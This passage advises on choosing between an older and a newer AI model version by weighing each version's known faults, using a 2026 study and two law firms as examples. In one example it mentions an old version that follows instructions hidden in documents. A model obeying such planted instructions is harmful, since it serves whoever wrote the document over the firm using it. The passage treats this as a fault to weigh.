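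Neither the old version nor the new one is reliably safer, though people often assume the old one is because it is familiar or the new one is because it is improved. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested successive models on judging the quality of software requirements and found that newer ones were not consistently better. A model could find more real defects and also raise more false alarms.

It helps to list each version's known faults, how often they occur, whom they affect and whether they can be remedied without switching versions. Lists for old versions tend to be longer because people have had more time to find the faults, so a short list for a new version is weak evidence that it has few. Months of use are evidence that the old version is reliable, but only under the conditions that arose during those months.

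Two law firms could read the same lists and choose differently. If the old version follows instructions hidden in documents and the new one drops clause numbers from leases, a firm that reviews contracts sent by strangers has good reason to upgrade at once. A firm that works only on leases it drafted itself has little risk from hidden instructions and would do better to wait until the provider fixes the numbering problem.
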